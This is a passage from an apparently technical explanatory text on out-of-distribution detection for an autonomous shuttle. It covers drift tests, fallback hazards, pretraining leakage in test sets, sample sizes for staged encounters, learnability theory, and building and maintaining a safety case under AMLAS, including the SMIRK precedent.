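| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, was the only one of these judges nearly fast enough to check all ten plans the driving model makes each second. It also produced the most false positives. Requiring two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm increased the share of Qwen's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches it caught from 88% to 60%.

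A mismatch is also an imperfect sign of danger. With Opus as the judge, the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe plans matched their explanations, so even a perfect consistency check would have accepted them. Nine unsafe plans are too few for a precise estimate. Yu and colleagues also removed unreliable explanations by hand, which a moving car can't do, and they never let an alarm affect the driving. Given these results, a mismatch is a reasonable extra signal, but a car would still need a monitor that checks the road itself.

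### Slow drift

Some changes are too gradual for any single image to look strange. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sensor mounting that degrades and lets the sensor vibrate more. They recommend looking for trends across sets of inputs as well as checking each input.

Suppose haze on the shuttle's lens raises the average strangeness score by 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution and the alarm threshold is 3.4 standard deviations above the old average, the share of ordinary images above it rises from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,500. Few people would notice. A test on a batch of n images compares the averages instead:

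z = (batch average − reference average) / (σ/√n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single score. With 1,000 independent images, z is about 6.3, which would almost never happen by chance. But 1,000 consecutive images cover only 100 seconds, perhaps on a single street. The team should take one image a minute over several days instead.

An average can miss some changes, such as half the images becoming stranger while the other half become more ordinary. Another test is to train a small classifier to tell last year's embeddings from this month's. If it does clearly better than chance on images it wasn't trained on, the distribution has changed. This test will also miss a hazy lens if the encoder ignores blur, so the team should track simple image properties too.

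Testing every day creates its own false alarms. At a 5% error rate, a daily test would report drift about 18 times a year when nothing had changed. A *cumulative sum* avoids most of these by adding up small deviations:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

where zₜ is the result on day t. Suppose the team investigates when S reaches 5. If the daily results are independent and normally distributed, a lasting shift that raises z by 1 triggers an investigation after about ten days on average. Without a shift, one happens only about once in two and a half years.

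The tests can't distinguish a change in the camera, such as a dirty lens, from a change in the surroundings, such as autumn leaves. The team could photograph the same board at the depot each morning, under the same lamp, so that any change must come from the camera. It should also keep the original reference images. If it replaces them with recent ones, the reference will drift along with the camera and the tests will miss the change.

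Drift rarely calls for braking. The team can clean or repair the sensor, then check whether its safety evidence still applies.

### Fallbacks that create hazards

A correct alarm can still lead to an accident. Ganai and colleagues give the example of a drone that avoids a fire engine by landing in a car park, where it could hit people. Yu and colleagues cite a real case in which a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over, a sensible fallback after most collisions.

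Braking hard in response to an alarm can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. A driver following 20 metres behind at the same speed has 45 metres to stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and equally hard braking, that driver needs 55 metres and hits the car. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, it stops in 67 metres and the driver behind has 87 metres to stop. Gentle braking is therefore safer when the alarm is uncertain and the possible hazard is far away, but an object close ahead may justify braking hard despite the risk of a rear-end collision.

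The fallback may also rely on the component that caused the alarm. Pulling onto the hard shoulder requires a clear view of the lane markings and of other traffic, so it's a poor response to a blocked camera. For each cause of an alarm, engineers should check whether the sensors and software the fallback needs would still work.

Stopping and waiting for an operator can fail when many vehicles stop at once. Suppose five operators supervise 200 shuttles, and each stop takes one minute to resolve. If every shuttle stops once an hour at random times, the operators have 200 minutes of work each hour and 300 minutes to do it. If a power cut turns off every traffic light and all 200 shuttles stop together, the last one waits 40 minutes. By then the shuttles may be blocking junctions and delaying ambulances. Testing one shuttle at a time wouldn't reveal this problem, so the team has to simulate the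 whole fleet. The team also has to give the shuttles a way to clear a junction without an operator.

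## Testing a detector whose pretraining data are unknown

Suppose the shuttle team stages encounters with a sofa, a mattress and a wheelbarrow, and the detector catches nearly all of them. CLIP's pretraining images surely included many sofas, so the test measures how well a detector built on CLIP handles kinds of objects that were in its encoder's training data. The detector may do much worse on a delivery robot that first went on sale after that training ended.

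*Pretraining leakage* occurs when a foundation model's pretraining data include images or classes that testers later use as unknown. For example, a detector might be tested on a photograph of a sofa. If the pretraining data included that photograph, the encoder may represent it unusually well, and the result may not carry over to another picture of the same sofa. If the data included only other photographs of sofas, the result should carry over to sofas but perhaps not to a delivery robot.

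Suppose a detector misses 4% of objects from classes in its pretraining data and 40% of all others. A test in which 95% of the objects come from the pretraining classes gives a miss rate of 5.8%. If only 75% of the hazards on the road come from those classes, the miss rate there is 13%.

Teams often can't check for leakage. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) notes that outsiders can often observe little or nothing of the pretraining data, especially for proprietary models. If the data are public, a team can at least search the captions. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) did this for LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. Concepts in one of the rarest groups each appeared in only 0.0003% of captions on average, which is still about 1,200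 captions. Models trained on the collection made systematic mistakes, particularly in the groups that captions seldom mention. However, a caption can leave out a sofa in the background, so a search that finds no mention of sofas doesn't prove that the encoder never saw one.

### Whether leakage invalidates the test

In their survey of CLIP-like detectors, Li and colleagues treat leakage as a threat to the standard tests and propose testing in specialised domains, such as pathology and remote sensing, where leakage is less likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust only because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, describes collecting data from outside a model's training distribution as a fundamental challenge.

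Others define OOD relative to the task, which makes prior knowledge of outliers a legitimate advantage. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) observes that training corpora are now so large that nobody can say precisely what a model hasn't seen, and suggests counting data as OOD if they are irrelevant to the main task. A text detector described in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* even depends on such prior knowledge. It compares the probability of an input x under a pretrained language model with its probability under a copy fine-tuned on in-distribution text:

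score(x) = log p_pretrained(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

Fine-tuning raises the probability of text similar to the fine-tuning data, so such text gets a low score. Other text gets a high score, but only if the pretrained model can already assign it a sensible probability.

The two positions conflict less if testers say which stage of training they mean. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm* defines an input as OOD relative to a particular stage, such as pretraining or fine-tuning. By this definition, a sofa can be in-distribution for the encoder's pretraining but OOD for the shuttle's street images.

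The safety claim determines which stage matters. If the team claims that the shuttle detects furniture, lost cargo and animals in its path, it can test with kinds of object that were in the encoder's pretraining data, as long as the photographs are new, because the shuttle will use the same encoder on the road. If the team claims that the shuttle detects kinds of object that nobody anticipated, tests with sofas are weak evidence, and the team needs objects that are unlikely to be in the pretraining data.

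### Known objects in the "unknown" test sets

Another fault of standard test sets is that many of their "unknown" images contain known objects. This fault, which also affected the tests of negative labels, inflates miss rates and can partly hide the effect of leakage. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) measured the problem in *In or Out?* by inspecting 400 random images from each of several collections that researchers pair with ImageNet-1K.

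| Test set | Images containing a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the labels overlap. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has one called "hay". Other images contain a known object incidentally, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky".

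If a share p of the test images contains known objects, the measured miss rate is

p × a + (1 − p) × m

where a is the share of those images that the detector accepts and m is its miss rate on truly unknown images. A perfect detector, set to accept 95% of known images, would score 0.595 × 0.95 ≈ 57% on Places when it should score zero.

Contamination also distorts comparisons between detectors. With one vision transformer, removing the contaminated images from Species lowered FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points when the detector used the highest class probability and by 33.2 points when it used Mahalanobis distance. The contaminated images had therefore hidden part of Mahalanobis distance's advantage. Contamination can also lower the scores of better networks more than those of weaker ones. In one photograph of a flying fox, the transformer recognised the oranges in the background, which are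 an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as a miss. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted this as a correct rejection.

Two methods can even change rank when they are tested only on the clean images. With the XCiT network, Mahalanobis distance missed 71.4% of the Places images, while a detector that used the highest raw class score missed 70.1%. On the clean images, Mahalanobis distance missed 52.3% and the raw-score detector missed 56.2%. Only about 150 of the Places images were clean, so this reversal could be due to chance.

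Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid these problems. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and the researchers checked every image themselves and left out the doubtful ones. Their best detector missed about 31% of the images on average, but the rate varied widely between classes. It missed 84% of the donuts, which it tended to confuse with bagels, and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals.

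*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* still relies mainly on the older sets iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) found a photograph that appears in both Places and ImageNet, although Li and colleagues' survey describes the four older sets as rigorously filtered.

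### Attempts to measure leakage

Direct measurements are rare. Bitterwolf and colleagues could make one because many of their networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger public collection with known classes. Nine NINCO classes also appear in that collection and 55 don't. The table shows how much this pretraining lowered FPR95, averaged over the six network designs they tested with and without it.

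| Detector's score | Nine classes seen in pretraining | 55 classes not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 14.2 points | 7.5 points |
| Mahalanobis distance | 10.4 points | 17.7 points |

Results are better for the classes seen in pretraining only in the top row. If leakage explained most of the benefit, both rows should show this. Bitterwolf and colleagues noticed no substantial difference between the two groups of classes overall, but urge caution because the groups differ in size and difficulty. Encouragingly, pretraining helped with classes it hadn't covered. But ImageNet-21K is far smaller than CLIP's training data, so the result may not apply to larger models.

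Pretraining on a class doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag it as unknown either. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals, but the best detector, whose network was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, accepted 98% of them as known objects. The pretraining data contained enough information to tell a fur seal from a sea lion, but the detector didn't use it.

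In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that vision-language models still don't recognise. They tested 37 models on 560 concepts, including some affected by changes over time. They counted a concept as recognised if the similarity between the image and the concept's name exceeded a threshold, which they calibrated for each model on 2,000 ordinary pictures. On the harder half of the images, no model reached 60%, and the models released in 2025 averaged 52.4%, barely above the 51.4% for 2024.

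Some of the failures may be labelling errors. The researchers initially kept wrong results from their web searches and relied on automatic filters to remove them. But they chose the harder images for their low similarity to the assigned concept, which a picture of the wrong thing would also have. A detector may also correctly flag an object because the encoder doesn't recognise it, so these figures aren't miss rates.

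Testers can rule out leaked images by making new ones. *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark of robot videos, includes a block of clips generated after the release of every model it tested, so none of those models could have trained on them. The shuttle team can do the same by recording its tests after the encoder's release date and noting the encoder's exact version. However, new footage of a familiar object, such as a sofa, still shows a class that may have been in the encoder's pretraining data. To test new classes, the team needs products that went on sale after the encoder's release or odd shapes built in a workshop.

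A comparison of old and new recordings is hard to interpret. *Test of Time* (2025) explains that researchers often take a drop in performance after a language model's cutoff date as a sign of contamination. It found no such drop in eight models on mathematics and physics questions covering 26 months. In the shuttle's case, performance could drop because the new streets are harder, or stay the same because both sets contain equally familiar objects.

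### A test plan for the shuttle

A detector's published score is a poor guide to how it will perform with different known images or a different model. De la Jara and colleagues compared seven zero-shot detectors on 17 sets of known images, and every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. Adding negative labels to MCM reduced its FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but increased it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. In a comparison of three vision-language models, changing only the model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 settings. De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result as well as the average, and testing again whenever the known images or the model change. The shuttle team would therefore need to repeat its tests if a supplier updated the encoder.

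| Test | Examples for the shuttle | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Far-OOD and near-OOD objects | Sofa; mobility scooter | Whether the detector catches only obvious hazards |
| One shift at a time, in steps | Visibility of 200, 100, 50 and 25 m; objects 20, 40 and 80 cm high | Where detection starts to fail |
| Combined shifts | Every object at every visibility | Failures that neither shift causes alone |
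| Specialised domains | Building sites; thermal images, if the shuttle uses them | Weakness on images that are rare on the web |
| Recordings after the encoder's release | New drives, new products, workshop-built shapes | Dependence on leaked images or classes |
| Corrupted inputs | Black, white, grey and frozen images; a half-covered lens | Missed camera faults |
| Whole-system runs | The same encounters with the detector on and off | Whether alarms prevent collisions |

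The combined tests need matching runs without the object. Suppose the detector raises an alarm in 96% of encounters with a sofa, both in clear weather and in light fog, but it also raises an alarm in 90% of the foggy runs when they are repeated without the sofa. If the fog and the sofa trigger alarms independently, the sofa triggers an alarm in only 60% of the foggy runs, because 1 − 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.96. The shuttle has to drive in light fog, so the team must stop the fog alarms, and detection of the sofa in fog could then fall to about 60%.

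Corrupted inputs are easy to make and can expose surprising failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues created sets of simple synthetic images and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of a set. With the ConvNeXt network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image, with or without the extra pretraining, while cosine similarity accepted none. A covered or broken camera could easily send the shuttle a black image, and an average across faults could hide a total failure on one of them, so the team should set a separate pass mark for each fault.

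For the whole-system runs, suppose the team simulates 200 encounters in which the shuttle would hit an object without the detector. The detector raises an alarm in 192 encounters, or 96%, but in 14 of those the alarm comes too late for the shuttle to stop. The shuttle therefore avoids 178 collisions, or 89%, and fails its 95% requirement. The team should also drive ordinary routes with the detector on and off, and count hard braking, passenger falls and near rear-end collisions.

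Developers should not see the final test objects in advance. If they adjust the threshold after each failed test and then reuse the same objects, the results will improve even if the detector is no better on other objects.

### How many encounters are enough

If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

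(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Any misses increase the number of encounters required.

| Misses in the test | To show a miss rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

The shuttle's requirement allows a 5% miss rate, so 59 encounters without a miss would be enough. But a detector with a true miss rate of 2%, which easily meets the requirement, would pass that test only 30% of the time. With 124 encounters and two permitted misses, it would pass about 55% of the time. If strange objects are ten times as common as the team assumed, the allowed miss rate falls to 0.5%, and the test needs about 600 encounters without a miss.

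The team has to set the number of encounters and the number of permitted misses before the test starts. If it keeps adding encounters until the result looks good, a bad detector gets extra chances to pass.

It is safer to count encounters than images, because neighbouring images are nearly identical. At ten images a second, the shuttle records 3,000 in five minutes, but those images might show only five objects. If the five objects are independent and the detector misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Treating all 3,000 images as independent would put the bound below 0.1%.

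A standard correction for repeated measurements estimates how many independent ones they are worth:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of images per encounter and ρ is the correlation between results for images from the same encounter. If the 3,000 images come from 150 encounters with 20 images each and ρ is 0.9, they are equivalent to about 166 independent images, and the bound is 1.8%. But ρ can't be estimated from a test without misses, because every result is the same. It is safer to count each encounter once, and to count 50 encounters with the same sofa on the same street as far fewer than 50.

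The bound also applies only to the kinds of encounter the team sampled. If 300 successful encounters consist of 100 each with sofas, mattresses and crates, the test provides no bound for animals. The bound for each sampled kind is about 3%, and the combined bound of 1% holds only if the three kinds are equally common on the road.

Suppose a share u of the dangerous encounters involves kinds of object that the team didn't test. In the worst case the detector misses all of them, so the overall bound is

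(1 − u) × 3/n + u

If u is 5%, the bound stays above 5% however many sofas the team stages. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough value for u by dividing the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in a random sample of encounters by the total number of encounters. If operators recorded 400 obstructions and 12 kinds appeared only once, about 3% of future obstructions will be of new kinds. This assumes that future roads resemble past ones and that operators recorded obstructions whether or not the detector flagged them.

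### What theory rules out

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend a 2022 conference paper on when any algorithm could succeed at OOD detection. They consider algorithms that learn only from in-distribution examples. Each situation an algorithm might face consists of in-distribution data, OOD data and the proportion in which they appear. They call detection learnable for a stated range of situations if one algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error in all of them as the number of examples grows.

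When known and unknown inputs overlap, an algorithm can't in general learn the best detector from in-distribution data alone. Suppose a blurred image could show either a known motorcycle or an unknown mobility scooter, and such images make up 10% of in-distribution inputs and 50% of OOD inputs. If a share α of all inputs is OOD, accepting these images causes an error rate of 0.5α, and rejecting them causes an error rate of 0.1(1 − α). Rejecting them is better if α is above 1/6. The training data contain no OOD inputs, so the algorithm can't learn α, and either choice is wrong for some values of α.

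Detection can be impossible even when known and unknown inputs never overlap. Suppose the shuttle's recordings contain no horse-drawn carriages. Carriages might be a rare part of the town's ordinary traffic that the cameras haven't recorded yet, or they might be OOD. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the algorithm builds the same detector, which is wrong in one of them. More recordings may settle the question for carriages, but there will always be rarer inputs that raise the same problem.

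Fang and colleagues proved this result for detectors of limited complexity. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extended it to detectors of any complexity, even when the algorithm can collect any number of examples before it stops.

Both papers also give conditions under which detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri show that it works if every unknown input is further than some known distance τ from every possible in-distribution input. The algorithm can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject all others. This rule never accepts an unknown input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the in-distribution region. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest reference embedding uses the same rule. However, the guarantee then depends on the encoder keeping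 unknown objects far from known ones, which can fail, as it did for the dogs whose embeddings fell among the cats'.

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. Their theorem doesn't imply that a particular detector will fail on a particular route, and it doesn't cover a detector whose encoder has already learned about objects such as sofas and horses from other data. That knowledge narrows the range of possible situations, so pretraining leakage can be a practical way around the theorem for the kinds of object in the pretraining data.

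For other objects, the shuttle team would have to assume that anything the shuttle could hit lies further than τ from every ordinary scene. No number of successful tests could prove this, because a single object, such as a mobility scooter, could still lie within τ of an ordinary scene.

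## Making the safety case and keeping it valid

The shuttle team has to assume some of what it would like to prove about unknown objects. A safety case states a claim, the context in which the claim holds, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it, so that an independent assessor can challenge those assumptions. It should also list *defeaters*, which are findings that would show the claim to be false or unsupported.

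### One argument for the shuttle

Suppose the team buys a frozen image encoder from a supplier, fits a Gaussian mixture to embeddings of objects from ordinary streets, and sets an alarm threshold. The safety case's main claim is that this monitor meets the shuttle's safety requirement, which includes missing at most 5% of dangerous encounters and causing at most one unnecessary stop an hour.

The context includes the ODD, the 30 km/h speed limit, the braking rate, and the exact versions of the camera, perception network and encoder. If any of these changes, the claim no longer covers the shuttle. Five smaller claims support the main one.

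| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching 95% keeps collisions below one in 10,000 hours | Hazard analysis, traffic records | The shuttle meets 18 dangerous objects in that time | The fleet meets many more |
| The monitor catches 95% | 124 staged encounters, at most two misses | Staged encounters resemble real ones | A third miss, or repeated misses of one kind of object |
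| False alarms cause at most one stop an hour | Ordinary drives kept out of training | The streets stay similar | More stops when the season changes |
| Leaked test images don't explain the results | Objects and recordings newer than the encoder | The supplier gave the right version and date | The monitor catches sofas but misses new shapes |
| Alarms come in time | Worst-case timing, whole-system runs | No other program delays the monitor | Alarms too late for the shuttle to stop |

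A defeater is most useful when the team sets a numerical threshold for it in advance. If the fleet is expected to meet 18 dangerous objects in 10,000 hours, it should meet about two in its first 1,000. At that rate, the chance of meeting six or more is only about 1%. If the fleet does meet six, the true figure may be nearer 60 in 10,000 hours. A monitor that misses 5% of them would then allow three collisions instead of one, so the safety argument could fail even though the monitor works as specified.

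The team also has to look for defeaters, because the log contains no alarm for a missed object. Remote operators, passengers and maintenance staff may know about objects that the software did not detect.

### Where AMLAS strains

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a six-stage method for building a safety argument about a learned component. Each stage ends with a template of claims that the team fills in with its own evidence.

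The first two stages turn the vehicle's safety requirements into measurable ones for the component, and they work much the same whoever trained the encoder. The method becomes harder to apply at stage 3, which covers data. The team has to show that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep a log of how it collected and processed them. The shuttle team can do this for its own street images but not for the encoder's pretraining images, which another company collected and may not disclose. AMLAS allows a team to reuse existing data if it explains why they suit the new purpose, but the team can't explain this for images it can't inspect. The guidance also concentrates on supervised learning, so its advice on checking labels doesn't obviously apply to an encoder such as DINOv2, which was trained without labels.

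Stage 4 requires a log that justifies the main training decisions, including the type of model, its settings and the software tools. The supplier made those decisions for the encoder, so the team can document only why it chose this encoder and how it fitted the mixture.

In stage 5, independent testers use data that the developers have never seen, and they record how they kept it secret. The supplier of a pretrained encoder is in effect one of the developers. Even if the shuttle company keeps its test photographs secret, the supplier may already have collected the same ones from the web, so the testers need new recordings.

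Stage 6, deployment, can make up for some of this. The team integrates the component, tests it in realistic scenarios, predicts how it will go wrong and monitors whether its assumptions still hold. One example in the guidance uses a majority vote over consecutive images to compensate for errors in single ones, but this works poorly when errors occur in several images in a row, as the shuttle's false alarms did.

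The shuttle team has two reasonable ways to fill the gap. It can treat the encoder as a bought-in part, make no claim about the pretraining data, and rely on its own tests, but then the safety argument covers only the kinds of encounter it tested. Or it can use the contract to require the supplier to search the pretraining data for the test objects and report what it finds. The search would provide better evidence, but a small shuttle company may not have the bargaining power to require it.

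AMLAS also assumes that the vehicle's own safety requirements are correct and leaves the proof to a wider safety case. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE, a method for making that wider case. Its eight stages derive safety requirements from an analysis of the whole system in its environment. In the wider case, the shuttle's team would have to justify stopping in the lane as a fallback. SACE is meant for complex but known environments, so it can't remove the difficulty with objects nobody anticipated.

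The railway paper adds that developers should check whether a system is feasible before investing heavily in it. A shuttle team could do this before buying an encoder by estimating how many staged encounters the safety case will need and whether the team can afford them.

### SMIRK, a published precedent

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for a component that includes an OOD detector. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its ODD is deliberately limited to a rural road on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case was still large because AMLAS requires 34 separate pieces of documentation.

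When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network checks whether it is a pedestrian. An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, checks whether the image is OOD. It learned from the training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt image's average squared error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the original image as OOD and does not brake.

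An OOD alarm starts the brakes on the shuttle but prevents braking in SMIRK. SMIRK does this to avoid *ghost braking*, in which a car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. A false alarm from the autoencoder can therefore leave a real pedestrian undetected. The table shows how the autoencoder affected results on the verification images, which engineers from a separate company used to test the system.

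| Measure | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, up to 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, up to 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Groups of five images with at least two misses, up to 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

YOLOv5 alone exceeded the limit on false detections. Adding the autoencoder brought the system well within that limit, but increased the number of images with missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. The system still met every requirement because the limits on misses were loose.

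Most of the extra misses also involved one person. The verification images showed a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Over all distances, 92% of the extra misses were images of men, so they must have shown the construction worker. His miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the woman's stayed close to 0.1%. The autoencoder was trained on people in casual and business clothes, so it probably flagged work clothes as unfamiliar. A safety case that reported only the average miss rate would hide this difference, even though people in work clothes are common beside real roads.

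The whole-system tests were more reassuring. SMIRK began braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and in 25 slightly varied copies. It avoided a collision in all but two of the original 25, and in those two the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. But the construction worker appeared in just four of those 25 scenarios, too few to show whether the autoencoder would sometimes prevent braking for him.

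The strange objects were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that using simulated data especially limits the value of such examples. SMIRK is a good model for organising and publishing a safety case, and for dividing results by type of pedestrian. However, it gives little evidence about detecting a sofa on a real street, and the questions about undisclosed pretraining data do not arise for its small autoencoder.

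### How much evidence each role needs

The same monitor needs very different evidence depending on what happens when it misses something.

| Role | What a missed detection can do | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting recorded images | Leave a hazard out of later training or tests | An audit of images the monitor did not select |
| Silent trial on a fleet | Nothing immediate, if the vehicle has other safeguards | Proof that the monitor can't delay or alter driving |
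| Advisory alarm | Cause harm if a person relies on the alarm | Trials with operators, including encounters the monitor misses |
| Sole trigger of a fallback | Cause a collision | The full argument above, with independent tests |

Sorting images is the easiest role to justify because a poor choice of images mostly wastes effort. USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* (2025) reports that the perception team at Ford Otosan, which is developing self-driving trucks, analysed each image five times with random variation in the network and chose images with inconsistent answers for further training. Accuracy improved by 3%, though it isn't clear how much the same number of random images would have helped. Sorting becomes dangerous if the team later treats the sorted collection as a complete set of hazards.

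In a silent trial, the monitor runs on real vehicles and records its alarms, but they have no effect. Hawkins and colleagues call this a shadow deployment and recommend it for testing a system in its real environment while an established system stays in control. For the shuttle, that means keeping a safety driver on board.

A silent trial measures false alarms quickly. Ten shuttles that each drive ten hours a day provide 100 hours of ordinary driving in a day, enough to tell one false stop an hour from two. Measuring misses takes much longer. At a rate of 18 dangerous objects per 10,000 hours, encountering 124 of them takes about 69,000 hours, or almost two years for ten shuttles. A fleet of 200 could do it in five weeks. Someone would also have to search the recordings for missed objects, because they produce no alarm.

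An advisory alarm leaves the decision to a person, but people pay less attention when a machine usually warns them. AMLAS calls for teams to consider this *automation bias* when they set requirements. Suppose a remote operator notices 90% of dangerous objects without help. With a monitor that catches 80%, the operator reacts to every alarm but notices only 40% of the objects the monitor misses. Together they catch 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 88%, slightly less than the operator did alone, and a test of the monitor by itself could not reveal this drop.

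If the monitor is the only trigger for a fallback, it has to meet the whole safety requirement by itself, because the safety case can't rely on a later safeguard. A team can sensibly start by using the monitor to sort images, then run it in a silent trial, and give it control of the brakes only when the evidence for that role is complete. Success in one role is not enough for the next, because a monitor can miss a fifth of all hazards and still be very useful for sorting images.

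### When the supplier replaces the encoder

Suppose the supplier withdraws the shuttle's encoder and offers a newer one that scores better on public tests. The new encoder accepts the same images and returns the same number of values, so the software runs without an error message even though the values no longer mean the same thing.

For example, in a two-dimensional embedding, the old encoder might place cyclists near (1, 0) and sofas near (0, 1), while the new one swaps these positions. Both encoders separate cyclists from sofas perfectly. But if the shuttle keeps its stored cyclist embeddings from the old encoder, it will accept every sofa and raise an alarm for every cyclist.

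The team would notice that failure within minutes, but a less obvious one is more dangerous. If the new encoder halves every distance from the reference images, an object that used to score 15 now scores 7.5, below an alarm threshold of 10. Ordinary streets also cause fewer alarms, so a team that counted only unnecessary stops would think the monitor had improved.

The stored embeddings, the Gaussian mixture and the threshold are therefore all invalid. Hawkins and colleagues require teams to repeat the deployment stage for every update of a component, and a new encoder reopens the data, training and verification stages too. The shuttle team would have to do the following:

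1. Keep the old encoder in service, if it is still safe and available, and record the new one's exact version and release date.
2. Embed all the reference images again. This is possible only if the team kept the photographs as well as their embeddings.
3. Fit the mixture again, including the choice of how many clusters to use.
4. Set a new threshold on ordinary drives that played no part in step 3.
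5. Repeat the tests with fog, darkness, rain and faulty cameras. A larger or newer encoder can be worse at these, as some of the DINOv2 results showed.
6. Run the new monitor on the recorded encounters and examine every object that the old one caught and the new one misses. Then stage fresh encounters for the final test, since the developers have now seen the results on the old ones.
7. Check the dates of the leakage tests. Recordings made after the old encoder's release may be older than the new one, so they no longer rule out leakage.
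8. Measure the timing on the shuttle's own computer and repeat the whole-system runs.
9. Run the new monitor silently beside the old one, revise the safety case, and have the assessor approve it before the new monitor controls the brakes.

The hazard analysis, the requirement, the braking tests, and the labelled recordings don't depend on the encoder, so they can be reused when it changes. A team with a well-organised safety case can trace which claims depend on which version and avoid repeating everything.

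An update to the perception network can invalidate the evidence even if the monitor stays the same. The requirement covers encounters in which the shuttle would hit something without the monitor, and a new network fails on different objects. Suppose the old network missed sofas, which the monitor catches, while the new one recognises sofas but misses mattresses, which the monitor catches only half the time. The monitor's success rate in dangerous encounters would then fall sharply.

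Suppliers sometimes change software without telling their customers, especially when it runs on the suppliers' servers. The shuttle can detect such changes by embedding a few fixed test images each morning and comparing the results with stored values. If the results differ from the stored values by more than rounding error, the shuttle should stay at the depot.

Changes in the environment can also make a safety case out of date. Hodge and colleagues point out that a new road layout may require a team to retrain both the main model and the detector and to revise the safety case. They recommend preparing an update strategy before deployment, covering how to respond immediately to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the cause.

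### Standards, proposals and law

Borg and colleagues explain that standards such as ISO 21448 set high-level requirements for a safety case, but each organisation decides how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken. A typical case is a camera and network that work as designed but fail to recognise a sofa in the road. A camera with a loose wire falls under an older standard, ISO 26262. Borg and colleagues describe the process in the draft of ISO 21448, in which developers verify that the vehicle handles known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. An OOD monitor could help with the search and reduce the remaining risk, but developers would still have to estimate how often it misses unfamiliar inputs.

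ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) described it, when it was still in development, as guidance on safety-related functions that use machine learning. In aviation, according to the same paper, NASA reports favoured assurance cases (another name for safety cases) as a basis for certifying increasingly autonomous systems, while the machine-learning guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, did not explicitly mention them.

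The documents have since moved on, and they differ in legal force.

| Document | Status | Does it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Standard, published in 2022 | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, published in December 2024 | Only if a law or contract requires it |
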